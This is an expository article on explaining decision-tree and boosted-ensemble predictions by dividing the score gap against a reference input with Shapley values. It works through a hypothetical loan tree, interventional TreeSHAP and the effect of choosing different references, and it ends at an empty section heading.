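# Explaining a decision tree's output by comparison with a reference input

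## What does it mean to explain a tree's decision by comparison?

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a short series of tests to its input, such as whether a loan applicant's income exceeds a threshold. One way to explain a prediction is to compare it with the tree's prediction for a second input, called the reference input, and divide the difference between the two scores among the features, which are the properties the tree tests. For example, a lender could calculate how much of the difference between a rejected applicant's score and an approved applicant's score comes from income and how much from debt. The result depends on which approved applicant the lender chooses as the reference.

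### Trees, leaves and ensembles

A tree begins with a single test, the root. Each outcome of a test leads either to another test or to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. With numerical features, a test usually compares one feature with a threshold and so has two outcomes. In the formal definition in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022), every test has a feature and a threshold, every leaf has a value, and each input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The value at that leaf is the input's score. Scores therefore change in jumps. A change in income that crosses no threshold does not change the score, and neither does a change only in features that the input's path never tests.

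Computers learn trees from examples with known outcomes. *Decision trees* (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, recursive partitioning. The algorithm tries candidate tests on the training examples, keeps the one most informative about the outcome, splits the examples by it, and repeats the search within each part. For a numerical outcome, a test is informative if the outcome has little variance within each part. The algorithm stops splitting a part when all its examples have the same outcome or there are too few of them to be statistically meaningful.

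Single trees are easy to read but less accurate than more complex models, so practitioners usually combine many of them into an ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the examples, chooses each test from a random subset of the candidates, and averages the results (or takes a majority vote). Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Blockeel and colleagues reported in 2023 that many practitioners regarded one boosting program, XGBoost, as the method of choice for data in tables. More recently, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found no dominant winner among boosted trees, neural networks, and a network pretrained on synthetic tables. It ran the boosted trees and neural networks with default settings on 3,030 datasets, and the pretrained network on the 1,815 datasets small enough for it.

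Combining several hundred trees improves accuracy but makes the output harder to understand. Anyone can follow one input down a single tree. A person could also follow it down every tree and add up the leaf values, but would learn very little from the resulting list of tests.

### A small loan tree

A hypothetical lender scores applicants with a tree that uses three features: yearly income in thousands, debt as a percentage of income, and years in the current job. The root tests whether income exceeds 40. If it does, the tree tests debt next. Otherwise, it tests years in the current job. The lender approves applicants who score 0.5 or more.

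| Income | Second test | Score | Training applicants in the leaf | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 5 years or fewer in the job | 0.1 | 30 | rejected |
| 40 or less | more than 5 years in the job | 0.6 | 20 | approved |
| more than 40 | debt of at most 35% | 0.9 | 30 | approved |
| more than 40 | debt above 35% | 0.3 | 20 | rejected |

The explained input is an applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 50 and 2 years in the job. Three other applicants, all approved, can serve as references.

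| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0.1 |
| A | 60 | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 8 | 0.6 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 8 | 0.9 |

The explained applicant's path goes through the income and tenure tests and ends at 0.1. It includes no debt test, so a description of the path would omit the applicant's high debt, even though the same debt would have counted decisively against an applicant with a higher income.

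### Feature credit needs a comparison

The usual alternative to retelling the path is feature attribution, which assigns each feature a credit, a signed number for its part in the score. Credits are additive when they sum to the quantity being explained. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), that quantity is always a difference, because every additive method measures the score against some reference point, whether or not its users state one. The reference may be an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample of training examples, or one chosen case.

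The question "Why did this applicant score 0.1?" is therefore incomplete until we choose a reference to compare the score with. The applicant scored 0.38 below the average of the 100 training applicants, which is 0.48, but 0.5 below applicant B and 0.8 below applicant A. The choice of reference determines the total difference that a method has to divide among the features.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show the effect on real loans. They trained boosted trees to predict default from five features in data from Lending Club, an online lender, and picked a high-income borrower whom the model rejected with a risk score of 0.28. They compared this borrower first with applicants in general and then with accepted applicants only, averaging the credits over many references each time. In the first comparison, the number of recently opened accounts received a credit of 0.10,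 while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. In the second, those three features each received between 0.02 and 0.03, and recently opened accounts still received the most, at 0.11. The shift is modest but far larger than the sampling error, which was below 0.001. Someone who saw only the first set of credits would conclude that income and credit score had played no part in the rejection.

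### Fact and foil

Philosophers have described this dependence on the comparison outside machine learning. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts by observing that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. A cause that explains the fact against one foil may not explain it against another. For example, a drought can explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one rather than a neighbour that suffered the same drought. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that people explain contrastively. They want to know why P happened instead of Q, and often leave the listener to infer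 Q.

The foil, which is what a decision is compared with, can be another outcome or another case. In "Why did the lender reject this applicant instead of approving them?", the foil is a class, an imagined approval of the same person. In "Why did this applicant score lower than applicant A?", the foil is a particular input, and both scores are real. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, calls the first kind of question counterfactual and the second bi-factual.

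*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) uses a class as the foil. Its method, which works with any classifier, trains a small tree to imitate the classifier near one input. It finds the leaf where the input lands and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil class, then reports only the tests that separate the two. Explanations averaged 1.33 tests across three standard datasets and four types of classifier. Applied directly to the loan tree, the same search starts at the 0.1 leaf and finds the approving 0.6 leaf beside it, separated only by the tenure test. The answer to "why rejected, and not approved?" is then that the applicant has not been in the job for more than 5 years.

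That answer does not explain the difference from applicant A, who has also been in the job for 2 years. In a similar medical example from Lipton, untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones did not also have syphilis. A feature that the explained applicant shares with A cannot account for the difference in their outputs, so the whole 0.8 must come from income and debt.

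The loan decision has only two outcomes, so approval is the only class foil. This makes the answer close to a counterfactual, which is an input near the explained one that receives a different decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes the same point about two-class tasks in general. A particular input is a much narrower foil. In the 2021 paper, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, but assigning credit against a single reference input fits that description well. Laberge and Pequignot present it as a way to explain why a model predicts a higher risk of stroke for person A than for person B.

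People who ask about another case may not care much about that case. Lipton argues that people who ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill are often interested only in Smith, and Jones stands in for a Smith who stayed healthy. Likewise, a rejected applicant who asks about A may want to know what separates their rejection from a case in which they were approved. How useful the comparison is for this purpose depends on how well A stands in for an approved version of the applicant.

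### Hybrid inputs

To divide the gap between two inputs' scores, a method must measure how each feature affects the score. It does this with hybrid inputs, which take some feature values from the explained input and the rest from the reference. For example, combining A's income of 60 and 2 years in the job with the explained applicant's debt of 50 gives the hybrid (60, 50, 2), which passes the income test, fails the debt test and scores 0.3. Changing only the debt lowers A's score by 0.6, although the explained applicant's own path contains no test of debt.

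Let $x$ be the explained input, $r$ the reference, $N$ the set of all $n$ features and $S$ any subset of $N$. Let $v(S)$ be the score of the hybrid that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all others from $r$. The hybrid is $r$ when $S$ is empty and $x$ when $S=N$. With three features, there are eight choices of $S$. Because A and the explained applicant have the same value for years in the job, only four of the eight hybrids are distinct.

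A hybrid may not resemble a real person, but the tree will still score it. Laberge and Pequignot point out that replacing one value regardless of the others breaks any correlations the features have in the data.

### The Shapley value

Start at the reference and switch the features to their explained values one at a time. Each switch moves the score by some amount, possibly zero, and the moves add up to the whole gap. The trouble is that the amounts depend on the order of switching. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the profit of a joint venture among its participants, removes this dependence by averaging over all orders. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, spell out the analogy for trees: features are the players, the prediction is the profit, and a player who stays away has the reference value. The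 credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ switches after exactly the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which that happens. With three features, this share is one third when $i$ switches first, one third when it switches last, and one sixth for each of the two features that could come before it when it switches second.

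Laberge and Pequignot work through a minimal case in which a function returns 1 if two features are both positive and 0 otherwise. The explained input is (1, 1) and the reference is (−1, −1), so there is a gap of 1 to divide between the features. Whichever feature switches from −1 to 1 first leaves the output at 0, because the other is still negative, and whichever switches second raises it to 1. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each receives a credit of one half.

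Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four properties together. First, the credits sum to the gap, $f(x)-f(r)$, where $f$ is the model's score. When the explained applicant is compared with A, the credits total −0.8, which is negative because the applicant scores lower than A. Second, a feature gets zero credit if switching it never changes the score, whatever else has already been switched. This covers features that the model ignores and features on which the two inputs agree, such as years in the job in the comparison with A. Third, two features get equal credit if switching either one always has the same effect. Fourth, if a model's score is the sum of two trees' scores, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two trees, so the method extends from one tree to a boosted ensemble of any size.

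Shapley's theorem guarantees unique credits only once someone has defined $v(S)$. Merrick and Taly computed the exact credits for one man in a toy hiring model that recommends every male applicant and no one else. They used four published methods, all of which invoke Shapley's theorem, and being male received 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. The method that gave it 0.05 also gave 0.05 to skill at lifting, which the model does not use. The methods differ in how they fill in the features that have not switched. A single reference input fully determines how to fill them in, but it makes every credit relative to that input.

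Using the formula directly is practical only for models with few features. Each subset of features needs its own hybrid and its own score, and the number of subsets grows from 8 for three features to more than a billion for 30. For trees, an algorithm called interventional TreeSHAP computes exactly the same values from the leaves that the two inputs and their hybrids can reach, without scoring each hybrid separately.

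## How is the difference between two inputs divided among the features?

A comparison with one reference can be treated as a game in which the features are the players and the value $v(S)$ of a group $S$ of features is the score of its hybrid. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) named the Shapley values of this game Baseline Shapley. They contrasted it with a game that fills in the missing features by averaging over the data points that share the explained input's known values. In that second game, unlike in Baseline Shapley, a feature can receive credit without affecting the model's output. In one of their examples, the model squares one feature and ignores the other, yet each receives half of a difference of about 22.5 because the two features take their unusual values together.

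### Calculating the credits from hybrids

Comparing the rejected loan applicant with applicant A involves only four distinct hybrids, so it can be done by hand.

| Features taken from the explained applicant | Income, debt, years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none (this is A) | 60, 20, 2 | 0.9 |
| income | 30, 20, 2 | 0.1 |
| debt | 60, 50, 2 | 0.3 |
| income and debt (this is the explained applicant) | 30, 50, 2 | 0.1 |

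If income switches before debt, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when income switches and doesn't change when debt does, so income accounts for −0.8 and debt for 0. If debt switches before income, the score falls to 0.3 and then to 0.1, so debt accounts for −0.6 and income for −0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.5 for income and −0.3 for debt. Years in the job gets 0 wherever it comes in the order. The three credits sum to −0.8, the full change in the score.

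Switching income lowers the output by 0.8 at A's debt and by 0.2 at the rejected applicant's debt. Income's credit of −0.5 is the average of these two effects and doesn't match any single switch in the table. Making A the explained input and the rejected applicant the reference gives the same credits with opposite signs.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee write in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees* that calculating all $n$ credits this way takes time on the order of $n \times 2^n$ times the depth of the tree, since every hybrid has to be run through the tree. They also note that many hybrids follow the same path to the same leaf, so the brute-force method examines that path repeatedly when once would be enough.

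### A tree as a sum of paths

Interventional TreeSHAP avoids this repetition by working through leaves instead of hybrids. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) described it as Independent Tree SHAP, and Laberge and Pequignot later published the first detailed proof that it is correct. Their proof starts by splitting the tree into its root-to-leaf paths. Each path acts as a small model that outputs the leaf's value for an input that satisfies every condition along the path, and 0 for any other input. An input satisfies all the conditions of exactly one path, so the outputs of all the paths add up to the tree's score. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can find the credits for each path separately and then add them up.

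A path consists of edges, each leading from a test to one of its two outcomes. An input passes an edge if its value for the tested feature gives that outcome, even if the input never reaches that test. For each edge, there are four possibilities: both inputs pass it, only the input being explained does, only the reference input does, or neither does.

| Who passes the edge | What a hybrid needs in order to pass it |
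|---|---|
| the explained input only | the explained input's value of the feature |
| the reference only | the reference's value of the feature |
| both | either value |
| neither | impossible, because both available values fail |

No hybrid can follow a path that contains a "neither" edge. The path therefore outputs 0 for every hybrid and adds nothing to any feature's credit.

A path can also be closed because it tests one feature more than once and neither input's value passes all of those tests. The loan tree tests each feature at most once on a path, but larger trees often test a feature again with a new threshold. Suppose that a path required an income above 40 and, further down, an income of at most 50. A's income of 60 passes only the first test, and the explained applicant's income of 30 passes only the second. A hybrid has one of these two incomes, so it fails one of the tests, even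 though an income of 45 would pass both.

For every other path, let $S_x$ be the features that must come from the explained input, and $S_r$ the features that must come from the reference, for a hybrid to reach the leaf. The remaining features don't affect whether it does. Only one of the $2^{|S_x|+|S_r|}$ possible combinations of sources for the features in $S_x$ and $S_r$ reaches the leaf, and all the others score 0 on this path.

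Nadel and Wettenstein reach the same rules by writing each path as a statement in Boolean logic. In their example, a leaf with the value 4 requires an age below 55, a blood sugar of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210. The explained person has 35, 60 and 200, and the reference person has 60, 80 and 180. The statement for this leaf is therefore "age is present and sugar is missing", where "present" means taken from the explained person. The statement omits cholesterol because both people have levels below 210.

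### The credit from one leaf

The credits for a path depend on which orders of switching the features lead to its leaf. Let $a$ be the number of features in $S_x$ and $b$ the number in $S_r$. The hybrid is at the leaf when all $a$ features in $S_x$ have switched and none of the $b$ features in $S_r$ has. Starting from the reference, it therefore reaches the leaf only in orders where all of $S_x$ switches before any of $S_r$, which make up a fraction $a!\,b!/(a+b)!$ of all orders.

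In each of these orders, the last feature of $S_x$ to switch raises the path's output from 0 to the leaf's value, $w$. The first feature of $S_r$ to switch then lowers it from $w$ to 0. Each feature in $S_x$ is the last of its group equally often, and each feature in $S_r$ is the first of its group equally often. Dividing the fraction by $a$ or by $b$ gives the two formulas that Laberge and Pequignot prove:

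$$\phi_i=\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,w\quad\text{if } i\in S_x,\qquad \phi_i=-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,w\quad\text{if } i\in S_r$$

All other features get zero from this path. In the medical example, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so age gets +2, half of the leaf's value, and sugar gets −2.

The formulas can ignore every feature outside $S_x$ and $S_r$, even if the model has hundreds of them. Such a feature is idle: it has no effect on the path, so it can switch at any moment without changing the order of the rest. Laberge and Pequignot prove that idle features can be ignored by pairing each group that lacks the idle feature with the same group plus that feature. Both groups in a pair give the same effect, and their weights add up to the weight of the smaller group in a game with one player fewer. Removing the idle features one by one leaves only those in $S_x$ and $S_r$, which number at most six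 on a path with six tests.

### The loan applicant against A, leaf by leaf

The loan tree has four leaves, so the comparison with A requires four small calculations.

| Leaf | Who passes each edge | Income | Debt | Years | Leaf's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | income of 40 or less: explained only; 5 years or fewer: both | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | income of 40 or less: explained only; more than 5 years: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
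| 0.9 | income above 40: reference only; debt of at most 35%: reference only | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.3 | income above 40: reference only; debt above 35%: explained only | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.80 |

At the 0.1 leaf, $S_x$ contains only income and $S_r$ is empty, so income gets the full 0.1. At the 0.9 leaf, income and debt are both in $S_r$, so each gets minus half of 0.9. At the 0.3 leaf, debt is in $S_x$ and income is in $S_r$, so debt gets plus half of 0.3 and income gets minus half. Each feature's total matches its credit from the hybrids.

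The last column shows why the credits always add up to the gap. The explained applicant's own leaf contributes its full value, A's leaf contributes minus its full value, and the 0.3 leaf, which neither applicant reaches, adds nothing to the total. But the 0.3 leaf does affect how the total is divided, lowering income's credit by 0.15 and raising debt's by the same amount. If the lender changed that leaf's score to 0.9, debt's credit would become 0 and income's would become −0.8. If the lender changed it to 0.1, each would get −0.4. Neither change would affect either applicant's score. So the explanation depends partly on how the tree scores high-income, high-debt applicants, even though neither applicant in the comparison is one.

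The explained applicant's path never tests debt, so debt's share of the difference from A comes from the leaves on A's side of the tree. A list of the tests on the applicant's path would leave out debt, which accounts for three eighths of that difference, and include years in the job, which accounts for none of it.

A tree's scores change only at thresholds, so A's income could be 41 or 400 instead of 60 without changing any credit. This can surprise a reader who expects a larger difference in income to produce a larger credit.

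### Walking the tree once

A program does not need to list the paths and classify their edges separately. Laberge and Pequignot show that it can build $S_x$ and $S_r$ while moving down from the root, and skip closed paths before reaching their leaves. At each test, it compares where the two inputs would go:

- If both inputs go the same way, the program follows them and leaves the two sets unchanged. The other branch begins with a "neither" edge, so nothing below it can contribute.
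- If they part at a feature that is already in one of the sets, the program follows only the input that supplies that feature. Following the other would ask for both values at once.
- If they part at a feature in neither set, the program visits both branches. It adds the feature to $S_x$ on the explained input's side and to $S_r$ on the reference's side.

The income test at the root of the loan tree sends the two applicants different ways, so the program visits both sides. On the explained applicant's side, it reaches the tenure test, which sends both applicants the same way, so it visits the 0.1 leaf but not the 0.6 leaf. On A's side, it reaches the debt test, which sends them different ways, so it visits both the 0.9 and the 0.3 leaves. At each leaf it visits, it applies the two formulas and adds the results to the running credits.

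With a yes-or-no record of which features are in which set, each test takes a fixed amount of work, and each leaf takes work proportional to the number of features. Chen and colleagues describe how to remove this dependence on the number of features. At any leaf, all features in $S_x$ get the same number and all features in $S_r$ get another, so the program can pass the two numbers back up the tree, keeping a separate sum of each. At a test where the inputs take different branches on a new feature, that feature's credit grows by the sum of the positive numbers from the explained input's side and the negative numbers from the reference's side. For income, at the root of the loan tree, this is 0.1 from the left and −0.45 − 0.15 from the right, which gives −0.5 in one step.

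The total work is then proportional to the number of tests and leaves in the tree. A tree with six levels of tests has at most 127 tests and leaves, whatever the number of features. Chen and colleagues argue that no method can make a single comparison with a lower time complexity, because the program has to find where all the hybrids go.

The usual alternative to an exact algorithm is to estimate the credits by sampling hybrids. *Explainable AI for Trees* estimates that, for its explanations of a kidney disease model with 333 features, reducing the random error to 1% of the tenth-largest feature impact would have taken almost two days of processor time. The exact method for trees has no sampling error.

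### From one tree to an ensemble

The same algorithm works for a boosted ensemble. Each switch changes the ensemble's score by the sum of the changes in its trees, so a feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the individual trees. In a random forest that averages its trees' scores, it is their average. The program walks each tree separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of trees.

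The scaling has to match the way the ensemble combines its trees. shapiq, a Python library for this kind of explanation, divides each tree's output by the number of trees in scikit-learn ensembles, and uses the raw scores of classifiers built with XGBoost or LightGBM, another boosting program. Raw scores matter because a boosted classifier typically adds up log-odds and converts the sum to a probability at the end, and the credits add up across trees only before that conversion.

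A lender may still want credits in units of probability. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) treat the conversion from raw score to probability as another model applied to the ensemble's output. For a single reference, their method multiplies every credit by the change in probability divided by the change in raw score. The credits then sum to the difference in probability and keep their relative sizes. They only approximate the Shapley values for the probability itself, because the conversion compresses some score changes between hybrids more than others.

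Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that credits relative to a single reference input can be computed in polynomial time for ensembles that sum or average scores, but that computing them is NP-hard for ensembles that choose a class by voting. NP-hardness means that no algorithm can be fast in every case unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (P = NP).

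The proof turns a logic puzzle into a voting ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of $m$ clauses. Each clause has a tree that votes yes if the clause holds and an extra feature is switched on. Another $m-1$ trees always vote no, so a majority for yes requires every clause to hold. The explained input is 1 everywhere and the reference is 0 everywhere, so the hybrids cover every possible assignment. The extra feature gets a positive credit exactly when at least one assignment satisfies the whole list. A method that always calculated this credit quickly could therefore also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

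Explaining the majority decision of a group of trees can be hard because the decision converts the total vote into a yes or no. A program can still explain the share of trees that vote yes by the ordinary method, because that share is an average.

For a single tree the step causes no difficulty, because the lender can replace each leaf's score with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, but this changes the answer. Against A, income and debt then get −0.5 each, since whichever switches first turns the approval into a rejection and leaves the other nothing to change. With the original scores, income and debt get different credit only because 0.3 differs from 0.1, and both of those scores lead to rejection. Someone who asks only about the decision therefore has no reason to blame income more than debt.

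### Interactions and grouped features

The same leaf-by-leaf reasoning can separate what features do alone from what they do together. Laberge and Pequignot adapt it to the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives each feature the effect of switching it alone from the reference and records the rest as interactions between pairs. With A as the reference, switching income alone lowers the output by 0.8 and switching debt alone lowers it by 0.6, but switching both lowers it by 0.8 instead of 1.4, so the interaction is +0.6. The ordinary credits don't show this interaction separately because they give half of it to each feature: −0.8 + 0.3 for income and −0.6 + 0.3 for debt.

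*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to interactions among any number of features, each of which can be calculated in a single pass over the tree. An interaction is zero unless all its features occur together on some path. In the loan tree, no path tests both debt and years in the job, so these two don't interact, whichever applicants the lender compares.

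Categorical features need a different adjustment. Many programs use one-hot encoding, which stores a category such as housing status as several yes-or-no columns, one for "owner", one for "tenant" and so on. If the explained applicant is an owner and the reference a tenant, switching one column at a time creates hybrids who are both or neither. Laberge and Pequignot avoid this by switching all the columns of a category together and counting them as one feature in $S_x$ and $S_r$. Housing status then gets a single credit, which generally differs from the sum of the credits its columns would get separately. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only when three columns are all 1, and a comparison switches each of them from 0 to 1. Treated separately, each column gets a third of the credit. If two of them are treated as one feature, that feature gets a half rather than two thirds.

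## How does changing the reference change which features appear?

The comparison with A attributes the rejection to income and debt, and not to years in the job. A comparison with B or C attributes the same rejection to a different set of features.

| Reference | Income, debt, years | Gap to explain | Income's credit | Debt's credit | Years' credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 20, 2 | −0.8 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
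| B | 35, 20, 8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| C | 60, 20, 8 | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The explanations against references A and B have no features in common. Most surprisingly, debt gets no credit against B, even though all three references have a debt ratio of 20, far below the rejected applicant's 50.

### Which features can receive credit

Switching one feature of a hybrid, such as debt, from the reference's value to the explained applicant's changes the hybrid's path only if it reaches a debt test where the two values give different outcomes. Otherwise, the hybrid ends at the same leaf and its score doesn't change. Debt's credit is an average of these score changes, so it is zero if no hybrid reaches such a test.

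A feature can receive credit only if the two inputs fall on different sides of at least one of its thresholds and some hybrid of them reaches the test that uses that threshold.

The first condition rules out years in the comparison with A, because both applicants have been in the job for 2 years. It also rules out income in the comparison with B, because B earns 35 and the explained applicant earns 30, both below the only income threshold, 40. Income would still get zero if B earned 5, but it would meet the condition if one applicant earned 40 and the other 41.

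*WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) builds a fast algorithm on this fact. For each leaf, the algorithm reduces an input to a string of ones and zeros that records which tests on the path the input passes. If a path tests two features, as every path in the loan tree does, each input has one of four strings, so an input and a reference can form 16 possible pairs. Only eight of these pairs produce credits, and the algorithm can work them out in advance without knowing anyone's income or debt.

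A feature can appear in the explanation when its reference value crosses a threshold. In Nadel and Wettenstein's medical example, the leaf requires a cholesterol level below 210, and the person whose result is being explained has 200. Raising the reference person's level from 180 to 209 changes nothing. At 210, the reference person fails the test, so cholesterol gets a credit of +0.67 from this leaf. Age's credit from the leaf falls from +2 to +0.67, and sugar's changes from −2 to −1.33.

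The thresholds of a tree divide the possible inputs into the cells of a grid. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that the credits stay the same while the explained input moves within one cell. They also stay the same while a single reference input moves within one cell, since swapping the two inputs only reverses the signs of the credits. The loan tree has three thresholds, so it has eight cells, but only four leaves. A and C are in different cells but reach the same leaf, which doesn't depend on years in the job. Replacing A with C as the reference moves 0.25 of the credit from income to years in the job, even though the reference's score stays at 0.9.

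The second condition explains why debt gets no credit against B. The two debt ratios, 20 and 50, are on different sides of the threshold at 35. But the tree tests debt only for incomes above 40, and every hybrid of these two applicants has an income of 30 or 35. If B's income rose to 60, B would become identical to C and debt would get −0.30, even though B's debt would be the same. So whether a feature appears can depend on the reference's value for a different feature, and knowing which features differ between two applicants isn't enough to predict which will get credit.

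The program described earlier checks both conditions as it walks down the tree. The features that can receive credit are those for which the program visits both branches of a test. With B as the reference, the program follows both applicants to the low-income side and splits only at the tenure test. With C, it splits at the income test and then at the tenure and debt tests below, so all three features can appear.

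### The comparison with C

All eight hybrids of C and the explained applicant are different.

| Features taken from the explained applicant | Income, debt, years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none (this is C) | 60, 20, 8 | 0.9 |
| income | 30, 20, 8 | 0.6 |
| debt | 60, 50, 8 | 0.3 |
| years | 60, 20, 2 | 0.9 |
| income and debt | 30, 50, 8 | 0.6 |
| income and years | 30, 20, 2 | 0.1 |
| debt and years | 60, 50, 2 | 0.3 |
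| all three (this is the explained applicant) | 30, 50, 2 | 0.1 |

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out the Shapley formula for three features, which has four terms for each feature. For income, the two middle terms are its effects after debt and after years:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13(0.6-0.9)+\tfrac16(0.6-0.3)+\tfrac16(0.1-0.9)+\tfrac13(0.1-0.3)=-0.25$$

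For debt, they are its effects after income and after years:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac13(0.3-0.9)+\tfrac16(0.6-0.6)+\tfrac16(0.3-0.9)+\tfrac13(0.1-0.1)=-0.30$$

For years, they are its effects after income and after debt:

$$\phi_{\text{years}}=\tfrac13(0.9-0.9)+\tfrac16(0.1-0.6)+\tfrac16(0.3-0.3)+\tfrac13(0.1-0.6)=-0.25$$

Income gets half as much credit against C as against A, although A and C have the same income. Against A, every hybrid has 2 years in the job, so one with a low income always scores 0.1. Against C, a hybrid keeps C's 8 years until years switches, and until then a low income leads to a score of 0.6. Income switches before years in half of all orders. In those orders, the score after income switches is 0.5 higher than it would be against A, which reduces the size of income's average effect by 0.25. When years switches later in the same orders, it lowers the score by 0.5,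 so its average effect over all orders is −0.25.

Debt's credit stays at −0.30 because debt affects the score only while income is still 60. In the half of orders where debt switches before income, it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, whether or not years has switched.

### Why a feature can meet both conditions and still get zero

One of income's four effects in the comparison with C is positive. If debt has switched and years has not, switching income raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6, because the hybrid moves from the high-debt leaf to the long-tenure leaf. Effects with opposite signs partly cancel in the average.

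A feature's effects in different orders can also cancel completely. A reference with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 50 and 8 years in the job scores 0.3. Switching income before years raises the score by 0.3, and switching it after years lowers the score by 0.2. Income's credit is the average, +0.05, which is positive even though the explained applicant has the lower income. If the lender changed the score of the long-tenure leaf from 0.6 to 0.5, the two effects would become +0.2 and −0.2, and income's credit would be exactly zero. A reader would conclude that income made no difference, although switching it changes the score in every order.

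A feature can also meet both conditions just because of how the tests are arranged. Suppose the lender rebuilt the loan tree with the debt test at the root and an income test below it on each side. Applicants with low incomes on either side would go on to the same tenure test as before, and every applicant would get the same score as before. But every hybrid would now reach the debt test, where B and the explained applicant take different branches, so debt would meet both conditions.

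Debt's credit against B would still be zero, because the two sides of the new tree give the same scores to low incomes. Filom and colleagues point out that credits of this kind depend only on the scores a model produces, not on how it calculates them. With the formulas of Laberge and Pequignot, the four low-income leaves of the rebuilt tree give debt −0.05, −0.30, +0.05 and +0.30, which add up to zero. The two conditions can therefore prove that a feature gets no credit, but not that it gets some.

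In an ensemble, a feature needs to meet both conditions in only one of the trees. Several hundred trees usually have many different thresholds for the same feature, so even a small difference between two inputs is likely to cross one of them. The conditions therefore rule out far fewer features than in a single small tree. A feature's credit can also cancel between trees, when it is positive in one and equally negative in another.

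### The "young or female" example

SHAP, a widely used Python library that includes interventional TreeSHAP, has an example called *Explaining a simple OR function* that shows how much the reference matters. It simulates 40,000 passengers, loosely inspired by the Titanic, who survive if and only if they are young or female. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees learns this rule almost perfectly and outputs nearly 1 for survival and nearly 0 for death. The example then uses four background sets to explain the prediction for a boy, who survives because he is young. A background set is a collection of reference inputs, and SHAP averages the comparisons with them.

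| Background set | Average score of the set | Credit for age | Credit for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| all passengers | 0.76 | +0.385 | −0.145 |
| those who died | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| survivors | 1 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| young women | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are only four kinds of passenger, so we can check these numbers by hand, starting with a single reference of each kind.

| Reference | Reference's score | Credit for age | Credit for sex |
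|---|---|---|---|
| adult man | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| adult woman | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| young woman | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| young boy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An adult man differs from the boy only in age, so the explanation attributes the output entirely to age. A young woman differs only in sex, but switching her sex has no effect because being young is enough for the tree to predict survival. Another young boy differs in neither age nor sex.

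The adult woman is the only reference who differs from the young boy in both features. If age switches first, she becomes a young woman and then a young boy, and both survive, so neither switch has an effect. If sex switches first, she becomes an adult man, who dies, so sex has an effect of −1. Switching age then brings the score back to 1, an effect of +1. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.5 for sex and +0.5 for age.

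Herren and colleagues show that a feature's credit against several references is the average of its credits against each one. If all four kinds of passenger are equally common, age gets (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375 and sex gets −0.5 / 4 = −0.125. If the references are only the survivors, one in three is an adult woman, so age gets 0.5 / 3 = 0.167 and sex gets −0.5 / 3 = −0.167.

SHAP acknowledges that the negative credit for being male may seem odd, since the boy's age already guarantees that he survives. The credit comes entirely from comparisons with adult women, and only when sex is switched first, which creates an adult man. Without adult women in the background set, being male would get no credit.

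A feature's credit also depends on the input being explained. Compared with the set of young women, the boy gets zero for both features, but an adult man gets −0.5 for each. For the man, only the second switch changes the score, whichever feature it is, as in the earlier example of two features that must both be positive.

### Why the printed credits differ from the exact ones

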